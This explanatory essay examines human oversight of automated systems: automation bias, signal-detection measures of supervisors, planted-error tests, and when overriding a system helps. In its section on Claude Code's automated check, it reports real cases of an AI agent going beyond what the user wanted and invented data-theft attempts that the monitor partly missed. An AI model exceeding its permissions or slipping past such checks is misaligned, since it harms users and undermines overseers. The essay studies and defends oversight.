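# Human oversight of automated systems: how owners' interventions, secrecy and adjustments affect its reliability and people's trust

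## What owners and supervisors do, and what trust should rest on

Human oversight of automated systems means having people watch a system while it works and step in when it goes wrong. Pilots do this with autopilots, radiologists with software that reads scans, and caseworkers with programs that sort benefit claims. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller working definition of oversight. Under this definition, an organisation deliberately gives particular people the task and trains them for it. They monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for action. The goal is to reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task, measured by how much less likely and less severe harm becomes. This is hard to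 measure because it means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the oversight, which nobody can observe directly.

Human oversight of an automated system involves three parties. The *owner* is the company or body that builds or runs the system and controls what others learn about it. (The AI Act splits this role between a provider, who develops the system, and a deployer, who uses it under its own authority. The split matters when the two know different things.) The *supervisor* is the person assigned to watch the system while it runs and step in when it goes wrong. *Outsiders* are the users, regulators, courts and members of the public who judge the system from what the owner lets them see.

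### Intervening, concealing and adjusting

Owners and the supervisors who work for them affect how well anyone can judge a system when they intervene in its work, conceal facts about it or adjust its behaviour. A hospital can illustrate all three. Gaube and colleagues describe a tool that checks head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability score. A radiologist reviews the tool's flags, interprets the images and decides what to do.

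An *intervention* is any human act that changes what the system does or delivers. It may be a takeover, remote help, a correction by hand or an *override*, in which a person replaces the system's decision with their own. Suppose a tool that reads scans misses a small bleed, but the radiologist catches it and the hospital issues a correct report. Unless someone records the tool's miss, anyone who later compares the hospital's reports with what happened to its patients will count the case as a success for the tool.

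*Concealment* means withholding or obscuring facts about a system's failures, functions or human help from people who need them to judge it. The word is often an accusation, but there are respectable reasons for concealing some things. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) accept in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI developers may withhold details of their training data to protect intellectual property, competitive position or security, but add that this can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed material. In the hospital, some secrecy helps oversight. A *planted-error test*, in which someone slips known errors into a supervisor's normal work and counts how many the supervisor catches, works only if the radiologist doesn't know which scans are planted. Secrecy harms oversight when a vendor withholds the list of scan types on which its tool does badly, because the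 radiologist then spreads attention evenly over easy and hard scans, and the hospital's safety officer has only the tool's average performance to go by.

An *adjustment* is a deliberate change by the owner to how the system behaves, through code, thresholds, instructions or training. If the tool misses too many bleeds, the vendor can lower the score at which it flags a scan. The tool then misses fewer bleeds but flags more healthy scans. After the change, last year's accuracy figures describe a version the hospital no longer uses, and the radiologist learned when to doubt the tool from that version too.

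A conscientious hospital and its vendor could do all of this in the same week. A failure that still gets through and harms or nearly harms a patient is called an *incident*. The term also covers a system acting outside its permissions.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human *in the loop* approves each decision before it takes effect. A human *on the loop* watches the system run and steps in when necessary. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) restates the difference in causal terms, which makes it easier to apply. Someone is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, a role Baum and Laux call a gate. Someone is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but they can prevent, change or override one, a role Baum and Laux call a switch. The screens for the two roles may look much alike, but you can tell the roles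 apart by what happens when the person does not respond. If the system waits for approval, the person is a gate. If it gives the person ten seconds to object and then acts, the person is a switch.

One person can have several oversight roles at once. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car needs its human's confirmation to change lanes, picks routes that the human may override, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The human can influence the emergency braking only through settings chosen beforehand, such as the distance that triggers it.

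Some owners are now moving people from approving each action to stepping in when needed. Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, uses an AI model to write and run software for the user, and by default it used to ask permission for individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 new sessions on several plans would start in a mode where an automated classifier reviews the actions instead, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user. One of the company's reasons for the change was that users approved 97% of the permission prompts anyway.

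Many users had already moved to on-the-loop oversight on their own. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The share of work steps that users interrupted also rose, from about 5% to around 9%. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users let the tool run and step in when something goes wrong.

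Neither position guarantees effective oversight. Gaube and colleagues point out that a supervisor must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly, and then have the authority, skill and means to act. Poland's public employment offices did not meet several of these conditions between 2014 and 2019, when they used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EDPS, the data-protection authority for EU institutions, reports that advisers could formally override the algorithm's category but had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

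In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase "human in the loop" now serves mainly to reassure people, much as greenwashing does about the environment, because it leaves out what the human does and whether it has any effect. They also see a legal incentive for owners to point to a person somewhere in the process, because EU data-protection law's protections for automated decisions apply only when a decision rests solely on automated processing. This loophole is limited, however, because the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, as Baum and Laux note.

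Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three layers of oversight, not all of which operate at the moment of decision. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects the tool's report on one patient. Systemic oversight deals with patterns over days or weeks, as when a system designer sees accuracy drifting and retrains the tool. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might order the retraining based on patient reports. The layers depend on each other for information. A radiologist who overrides the tool forty times without telling anyone does the real-time job well but leaves the designer without the information needed to improve the tool.

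### Misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes between the use, misuse and disuse of automation. *Use* is the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect of automation that could have helped.

Two habits account for much of the misuse. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of one's own checking. *Complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that has seemed reliable. A radiologist with automation bias looks at the scan but defers to the tool, while a complacent one has stopped looking closely. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency occurs when operators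 have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention, so it need not be a sign of laziness. Either habit can result in a human check that catches no errors. The EDPS concludes that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a person signs off on it.

Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. In an invented example for the hospital, 20 of every 1,000 head scans contain a bleed, and the tool flags 19 of them along with 10% of the 980 healthy scans. That gives 98 false flags and 19 correct ones. The vendor can truthfully advertise that the tool catches 95% of bleeds, but about five in six of its flags are wrong, so the radiologist may well start ignoring them.

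The fourth term, *abuse*, refers to a fault of the owner. Designers automate functions, and managers introduce the automation, without due regard for how it affects human performance, so the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse. This is a reason to examine how the owner designed the job before blaming a supervisor who misses errors.

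### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, separates behaviour, such as misuse and disuse, from the attitude behind it. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. Trust and reliance do not always go together. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but still work by hand because there is no time to engage it.

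Lee and See use *trustworthiness* to mean what an automated system can actually do. Trusting a system beyond its capabilities is overtrust, which may lead to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. When people trust a system less than its capabilities warrant, their distrust may lead to disuse. Paper-mill operators, for example, rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. *Calibrated trust* matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand.

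Trust in a system should depend on the task at hand. Lee and See ask how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, whether it attaches to a particular function or to the whole system, and whether it changes as conditions change. A radiologist who trusts the tool "about 90%" on all scans may be right about its average accuracy but wrong about its accuracy on every kind of scan.

According to Lee and See, trust can rest on performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that). An intervention makes the performance record a less reliable guide to the system, because the record then includes its helpers' work too. Concealment can hide the process and purpose, leaving people with only that same record. Lee and See report that trust with only one basis tends to be volatile.

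### Ten thousand decisions a month

A system might make 10,000 decisions a month, perhaps on insurance claims, and get 200 of them wrong. One supervisor reviewing every decision over 21 eight-hour working days, with no breaks, would have about one minute for each.

Two quantities describe the supervisor's work. The *detection rate* is the share of the system's errors that the supervisor catches. The *false alarm rate* is the share of the system's correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly rejects. If every catch turns a wrong decision into a right one, and every false alarm does the reverse, the number of wrong decisions that go out is

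200 × (1 − detection rate) + 9,800 × false alarm rate.

If the system makes 200 wrong decisions, a supervisor with a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 0.5% lets 80 of them through and adds 49 new ones, so 129 wrong decisions go out.

An approval rate is a poor guide to how well a supervisor tells good decisions from bad ones. If 200 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, a perfect supervisor would approve 98% of them. A supervisor who rejected 200 at random would have the same approval rate but catch only about four of the errors. Similarly, the 97% approval rate in Claude Code could come from careful users who seldom meet a dangerous command or from users who click without reading. Anthropic inferred that many were clicking by reflex, and noted that users reject 39% of the plans the tool proposes. That comparison helps a little, though a plan gives people far more to disagree with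 than a routine command does. The company's experiment with planted dangerous commands is much better evidence.

Now leave false alarms aside and consider three insurers, each handling 10,000 claims a month.

| | System's errors | Detection rate | Wrong decisions that go out | If the supervisor stops checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First insurer | 200 | 90% | 20 | 200 |
| Second insurer | 100 | 80% | 20 | 100 |
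| Third insurer | 20 | no supervisor | 20 | 20 |

Outsiders see 20 wrong decisions in 10,000 at all three insurers. That figure is the combined result of system, supervisor and owner, but it is easy to credit it to the system alone, which at the first insurer understates the system's error rate tenfold. A year later, the first insurer could look like the second if an adjustment halved the system's errors and the supervisor checked less carefully as a result, and outsiders would still see the same 20 wrong decisions.

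The confusion doesn't harm a customer who only wants to know whether to believe a letter from the insurer, as long as the arrangement stays the same. It causes trouble when somebody relies on the figure to change the arrangement. The first insurer might dismiss the supervisor, or sell the system to a company that has none. A regulator might allow ten times the volume with the same single reviewer, who would then have six seconds for each decision.

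Outsiders can also make the opposite mistake and credit the supervisor with checks that nobody performs. The EDPS warns that deployers and the people affected may both assume that operators will catch every anomaly, and that organisations may put off testing and repairing a weak system because a human is there to catch its errors. The first insurer would then be counting on its supervisor to detect 90% of errors at one minute per claim. It could check that rate against the system's raw outputs and the supervisor's corrections if these were kept, but its customers and regulator could do so only if the insurer showed them the records.

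## Testing whether a supervisor catches the system's errors

The first insurer can measure whether its supervisor really catches 90% of the system's errors, but it should check beforehand whether the job allows anyone to do so. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a supervisor needs four things to reduce risk. *Causal power* means being able to change what the system does or what follows from it. A supervisor lacks this if the stop button is disconnected or nobody acts on their objections. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough to see the risk and choose an action that would reduce it. *Self-control* means being able to decide on that action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or who is watching a fleet of self-driving cars on a day when nothing happens, may be unable to do this. *Fitting intentions* means wanting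 to reduce the risks and having no other duty that conflicts with doing so. For example, a manager who must keep a hiring tool fair but also invite only the best candidates faces a conflict when the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

Owners control most of these conditions through how they design the job. Time pressure can remove several of them at once. A supervisor who has only a few seconds per warning cannot learn enough to judge it, and has no real power to act on it if the override button works only for a split second. Paperwork can also weaken oversight. Sterz and colleagues suggest that supervisors who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output through if they expect the override to be hard to justify.

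The time a supervisor needs depends on the question. The EDPS points out that it takes less time to confirm that a photo shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows a driving offence. In its audit guidance, *Human review*, Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, expects owners to give reviewers a manageable caseload. An insurer can work out that caseload by timing careful reviewers who are under no pressure. If they need four minutes per claim, 10,000 claims a month take about 667 hours, which is work for four full-time supervisors.

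Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions law. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must reach its deployer in a form that lets supervisors understand its capacities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. *Article 14* takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

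These provisions cover the supervisor's power and knowledge fairly well, but they don't mention the supervisor's time or motives. They also set no minimum detection rate, even though a supervisor who is aware of automation bias can still miss most of the system's errors.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments as ways for an auditor to check compliance. With a checklist, the auditor checks whether the supervisor has been trained and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an owner can satisfy every item even if the supervisor catches no errors. In an experiment, supervisors watch the system for a set period and the auditor counts how many faulty outputs they detect and correctly override. This costs more and requires people who can run such studies, and results from one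 workplace may not apply to another. The auditor also has to know which outputs are faulty. That is fairly easy for a missed bleed but much harder for an unfair hiring decision, because definitions of fairness conflict. In insurance, a careful review can usually settle whether a claim decision was right, so the insurer has little excuse for relying on a checklist alone.

### Sensitivity and criterion

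*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the supervisor's task as a problem in signal detection theory. An output is either right or wrong, and the supervisor either accepts or rejects it.

The theory assumes that each output strikes the supervisor as more or less suspicious. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so the supervisor has to set a threshold and reject whatever lies above it. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the detection rate and the false alarm rate:

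d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A d′ of zero means the supervisor cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. A positive c means the supervisor rejects outputs only when very suspicious, and a negative c means they reject readily. The formulas assume two bell curves of equal width, which is only an approximation for real work.

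Suppose the insurer plants 50 wrong decisions over a month and the supervisor catches 20 of them. The detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 54%. The supervisor also rejects 10 of 200 decisions that two colleagues have confirmed as correct, which is a false alarm rate of 5%. Then

d′ = −0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.39

c = −½ × (−0.25 − 1.64) = 0.95

If the supervisor does as well on the system's own errors, they miss about 120 of the 200 in a month, with a confidence interval of about 92 to 145. The supervisor also rejects about 490 of the 9,800 correct decisions. The harm from these rejections depends on whether a rejected claim is reviewed again or goes straight out as a different decision, which matters for deciding when a supervisor should overrule the system.

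The same supervisor could produce quite different results by moving the threshold. The table keeps d′ at 1.39 and changes only the criterion.

| False alarm rate | Criterion c | Detection rate | Errors missed (of 200) | Correct decisions rejected (of 9,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.63 | 17% | 165 | 98 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 40% | 120 | 490 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 71% | 58 | 1,960 |

If a manager tells the supervisor to be stricter, the supervisor's results will probably move down this table. The detection rate rises, and the manager may conclude that the supervisor has improved, when the supervisor has only become more suspicious of every claim. More time, better information or better training can raise d′, so that the supervisor catches more errors at the same false alarm rate. A test that counts only caught errors cannot distinguish a higher d′ from greater suspicion, because a supervisor who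 rejects every claim would get a perfect score.

Accuracy figures can also hide a change in how much evidence people need before they report something. In Benk and Miller's *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, either alone or with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people who worked alone, so they made a different mix of mistakes. A further group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. Their threshold stayed close to that of the people working alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision on average, against 28.9 for people given a plain recommendation. Knowing more about the task made people better at telling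 whether a theme was present but had no effect on their threshold. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the result is only weak evidence about radiologists or claims handlers, but it is a good reason to record both miss and false-alarm rates when testing them.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic ran a planted-error test before it made automated review the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands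 (89%).

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's catch rate stayed flat. Habit and fatigue are the obvious explanation. Some of the drop may also occur because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may be overrepresented in the later results.

Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers. Real users of Claude Code reject 3% of permission prompts, and because nearly all of those commands are safe, their false alarm rate can't be much higher than 3%. If the testers also rejected 3% of safe commands, their d′ was about 0.9 early in a session and about 0.2 after 50 prompts, when they could hardly tell a dangerous command from a safe one. If they had stopped rejecting safe commands by then, the later d′ would be somewhat higher, and part of the decline would be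 a change in criterion, with testers approving everything more readily.

The same users reject 39% of the tool's plans, so they don't simply defer to it. But they also have to make dozens or hundreds of small security decisions a day at permission prompts, often in the middle of other work. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, so the user's detection rate at the prompt is zero in those sessions.

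Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers accept longer stretches of unattended work, so it would be useful for somebody else to repeat the study. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command and knew less than a project's owner would about which commands were normal. A developer guarding a live customer database would probably do better than 13.6%. But the gap between the testers and the automated check is 75 percentage points, and these weaknesses would have to be very large to explain all of it.

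### Errors that come with evidence

People may catch one kind of error well and another badly, even in the same session with the same system. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. After each answer, they saw an AI assistant's answer and the guideline and textbook passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the assistant's answer, and could then change their own.

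Over 736 decisions, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own errors with the assistant's help, but abandoned 23 correct answers for wrong ones. The overall improvement is real, but an owner who looked only at average accuracy would miss those 23 new errors.

The physicians' resistance to bad advice is closer to what a supervisor needs. In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. When none of the cited passages seemed to support the assistant, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When at least one passage did seem to support it, they kept their answer in 8 of 23 (34.8%). The passages had some value as a guide, because the assistant was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support for its answer, and 65.8% when they didn't. But relying on the passages made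 it much harder to catch the errors they seemed to support.

These percentages are rough because they are based on only 25 and 23 decisions, and the 95% interval for the lower one runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supporting passages at random, so the questions on which a wrong answer appeared well supported may simply have been harder. They also had no group that reconsidered its answers without the assistant, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from thinking twice. Even so, the difference is large enough to matter when designing a test. If the hospital plants only crude errors in its radiologists' work, it may measure a rate near 92% and miss the one near 35%.

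Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in all and found that a system's explanations may make it more acceptable but often don't improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Very technical explanations and very simple ones can both increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Getting people to put more effort into verification worked better. Romeo and Conti also cite earlier reviews which found that high mental load and hard-to-verify outputs made automation bias more likely.

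Letting supervisors do more research does not always help them catch errors either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that an AI model was usually but not always right, then let them check its answers online. After checking, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. In a separate study, reading arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

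Supervisors can also form their own view before they see the system's output, as Chanda and colleagues' physicians did. Sterz and colleagues and the EDPS both suggest this to limit the system's influence on the supervisor's judgment. It takes longer, so an owner might use it on a random sample of cases, then look for errors in those where the supervisor and system disagree.

### How to run a planted-error test

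X-ray screening has an established planted-error test called Threat Image Projection. As the EDPS describes it, software inserts realistic but fictional threats into the images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. The ICO says organisations might consider "mystery shopping" exercises, which give reviewers deliberately misleading information, but it does not list these among the steps it expects organisations to take.

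The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, which the insurer can collect from appeals, complaints and a careful recheck of a random sample of past decisions. It should include some errors that look well supported, for the reason that Chanda and colleagues' results suggest. Romeo and Conti distinguish between errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. A test needs both, so the hospital should plant scans with bleeds that the tool has failed to flag as well as healthy scans that it has flagged.

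The rate of planted errors should be low. According to the EDPS, vigilance falls when a system rarely fails, so a test in which every tenth claim is wrong would measure a supervisor who is more alert than usual. Fifty planted errors among 10,000 claims raise the share of wrong decisions from 2% to about 2.5%, which the supervisor is unlikely to notice. Reviewing them at a minute each takes the supervisor less than an hour a month, though preparing them takes longer.

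Supervisors should know that the owner runs such tests, but not when, or which cases are planted. Whoever prepares the cases should keep the list of them where supervisors and their line managers cannot open it, because a manager who wants good figures has a motive to drop hints. The planted cases also have to look ordinary. If they all arrive on Monday mornings or have claim numbers in an unusual format, supervisors will learn to spot them, and the detection rate will not measure how well supervisors catch real errors.

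A planted error must never take effect. In Anthropic's study, only the text on the screen was false, and the click had no dangerous consequence. An insurer can use invented customers, or copies of old claims with payments and letters switched off, and have the software withdraw each planted claim as soon as the supervisor has decided. Someone should try out the withdrawal before the first live test, including cases where the supervisor is off sick and the claim sits in the queue, or where the supervisor passes it to a colleague who rings the customer. In the hospital, a planted scan must never enter a real patient's record. The owner should also keep planted cases out of the system's performance statistics and retraining data.

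Measuring the false alarm rate requires a separate sample. The insurer can draw a few hundred ordinary decisions at random, have two people who did not see the supervisor's verdicts establish the correct answer for each, and calculate what share of the system's correct decisions the supervisor rejected. Counting all rejections isn't enough, because some of them are right.

Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate. If the true detection rate is near 40%, the insurer needs about 90 planted errors to estimate it within 10 percentage points either way, and about 370 to estimate it within 5. At 50 a month, planting 370 takes over seven months, and the system may have changed by then. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 60% to 40%, the insurer needs about 100 planted errors in each period. Even a supervisor who catches all 50 could still be missing around 6% of errors.

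Results for individuals are much less certain than results for a team. If five supervisors share the 50 planted errors and one catches four out of ten, that person's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. Disciplining anyone on that basis would be unfair. It would also be unwise, because supervisors who fear a bad score can protect themselves by rejecting more of everything, which would raise the insurer's detection rate but also its false alarms. A better use of individual results is to show people the errors they missed because, as Sterz and colleagues note, practice with a system's errors can help people recognise them later.

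It is less clear how often the test should be repeated. Langer, Lazar and Baum raise the possibility that it might be repeated when the system is updated or the staff change, but they don't settle the question. An owner that plants a few errors throughout the year doesn't have to decide when to retest, and the detection rate it measures includes times when supervisors are tired or busy.

### Supervisors who expect a test

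People behave differently when they know they may be tested, so a test might not show how supervisors normally work. This is a strong objection to a one-off test, because if the insurer announces one for March, it will learn only how its supervisor works that month.

This objection is weaker when testing is permanent. A supervisor who never knows whether the next error is real or planted has to treat both alike, so any extra alertness becomes part of the normal job. X-ray screening uses the technique partly to keep screeners alert. The measured rate then describes the owner's actual oversight, but only while the testing continues, so an owner that stops planting errors to save money should not keep quoting the old rate.

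Supervisors who expect a test can still miss errors. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, yet 86% of them approved the dangerous command. If knowing this made them more careful, they would have approved it even more often without knowing. A poor test result is therefore quite strong evidence of a problem, while a good result is weaker evidence that supervision works.

Supervisors who learn to recognise planted errors are a bigger worry. They may catch nearly all the planted errors and miss the real ones, and the owner will not see this in the test results. The insurer can compare the planted-error detection rate with the supervisor's record on real errors that later came to light through appeals or audits. These are a biased sample, since customers appeal against refusals but seldom against overpayments. Still, a supervisor who catches 80% of planted wrongful refusals and only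 30% of real ones has probably learned to recognise the planted ones. The insurer can also mix planted errors with real ones that auditors have found and ask an experienced colleague to tell them apart. If the colleague does no better than guessing, the planted errors are realistic enough.

### More people or an automated check

An owner with a poor detection rate can pay for more human review or add an automated check. Suppose the insurer hires a second supervisor exactly as good as the first, has both judge every claim independently, and rejects the system's decision if either objects. Together they catch 64% of errors, so 72 a month get through instead of 120. But the false alarm rate rises from 5% to nearly 10%, so they also reject about 955 correct decisions a month. The real gain would be smaller, because two people with the same training tend to miss the same difficult cases. The EDPS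 notes that a second reviewer who doesn't see the first one's verdict avoids the bias it can introduce.

Giving the existing supervisor fewer cases may be a better use of the same money. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study suggests that people do worse as they make more routine approvals. An owner can test this by halving one group's caseload and comparing its detection rate with another group's.

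An automated check does not tire, and it caught 937 of Anthropic's planted commands, while the human testers caught 143. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943, barely more than the check alone. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116.

Automated supervisors, like human ones, need to be tested both for missing errors and for rejecting correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The models caught nearly all the errors, and an owner who checked only the accepted work would have found almost nothing wrong. But the most affected model rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when it was shown no account of how the assistant had reached them,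 and 96% when it was shown a long, detailed one. Two of the five models barely changed. The models were always shown the evidence that exposed each error, so the high detection rates may not hold for errors that take some investigation to find.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's automated check had a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by its employees. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to steal data. These figures predate the company's later improvements, and they vary enough to show that a single detection rate describes an automated check no better than it describes a person.

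In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified a command as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work, for example, has not necessarily agreed to have its history overwritten. Users are in a good position to know what they agreed to, but the testers in the planted-command study had no project of their own and so no wishes that a command could violate. This is one reason to be careful about the study's six extra catches, since people might catch more of what the check misses when they are doing real work.

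This suggests running an automated check on everything and saving people's attention for decisions that are rare, hard to reverse, or dependent on what somebody wanted. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and says the automated mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, so an automated check can support the supervisor of such a system but not replace them.

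An automated check that uses a model from the same company as the system it checks may share some of that system's blind spots, and supervisors who see only a handful of cases a week may lose the skill to judge them. To find out how much each contributes, the insurer can send the same planted errors and confirmed-correct claims separately to the supervisor and the automated check, then count the errors that only one of them caught. If the supervisor catches a fair number that the automated check misses, the insurer should keep human review of those kinds of claim. If the supervisor adds almost nothing, the insurer can move most of those hours to harder cases and still plant errors among them.

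## Deciding when a supervisor should overrule the system

A supervisor who rejects a decision has to replace it with another, so overrides reduce errors only if the supervisor is right more often than the system in the cases where they step in. A supervisor who is excellent on average can still increase errors by stepping in on cases the system handles better.

### The break-even point

In the planted-error example, the insurer's supervisor catches 80 of the system's 200 errors in a month and rejects 490 of its 9,800 correct decisions. If each claim is either paid or refused, and rejecting a decision reverses it, the 120 missed errors and 490 wrongly reversed decisions add up to 610 wrong decisions, about three times as many as with no supervisor.

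The insurer can do better by having the supervisor work out each rejected claim afresh. Suppose the supervisor's own answer is right 90% of the time, whether or not the system was wrong. Of the 80 errors caught, the supervisor corrects 72 and gets 8 wrong. Of the 490 correct decisions, the supervisor gets 441 right again and 49 wrong. Adding the 120 errors the supervisor missed gives 177 for the month, 23 fewer than the 200 there would be without overriding.

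Now hold the detection rate at 40% and let the false alarm rate rise.

| | 5% false alarms | 7.3% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Errors caught but answered wrongly | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 49 | 72 | 98 |
| Wrong decisions that go out | 177 | 200 | 226 |

The break-even rate comes from setting the gains equal to the losses. The supervisor corrects 72 errors, and one false alarm in ten produces a new error, so 720 false alarms cancel the gain. That is 720 ÷ 9,800, or about 7.3%. In general,

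break-even false alarm rate = (errors caught × accuracy) ÷ (correct decisions × (1 − accuracy)),

where accuracy is the share of rejected claims that the supervisor then answers correctly.

Using the same accuracy for both groups of claims probably overstates the supervisor's accuracy on the system's errors, since these are likely to include many of the hardest claims. If the supervisor answered only 60% of the caught errors correctly, 201 wrong decisions would go out and the overrides would bring no improvement.

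Telling this supervisor to be stricter would backfire. At the strictest setting considered earlier, which catches 71% of errors with 20% false alarms, 268 final decisions are wrong. Even the best threshold leaves about 173 wrong.

Overruling a system is harder to justify when the system is more accurate. If the third insurer, whose system makes 20 errors a month, hired the same supervisor, the supervisor would catch 8 of those errors but also reject 499 correct decisions. The insurer would then issue about 63 wrong decisions a month instead of 20.

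An insurer can check whether overriding helps without knowing any of these rates. If the two kinds of error do equal harm, overriding helps when more than half of the changed decisions are improvements. In the 5% case, the supervisor changes the system's answer on 121 claims, correcting 72 and spoiling 49, so about 60% of the changes are improvements. In the 10% case, 42% are. A colleague who doesn't know which answer came from the system could recheck the 121 claims from the 5% case in about eight hours, at four minutes each.

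### Judges who overrule risk scores

The best evidence on overrides in practice comes from American bail courts, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial and a risk score predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, releasing 54% of the defendants it would have detained and detaining 12% of those it would have released.

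Comparing judges with the algorithm is difficult because a detained defendant cannot miss court or commit a new offence outside jail, so nobody learns whether release would have been safe. Angelova and colleagues got round this by using the fact that the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases indicate how such defendants behave when free. The researchers used these cases to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge. They held the share constant so that a judge's preference for releasing more people would not count as worse prediction.

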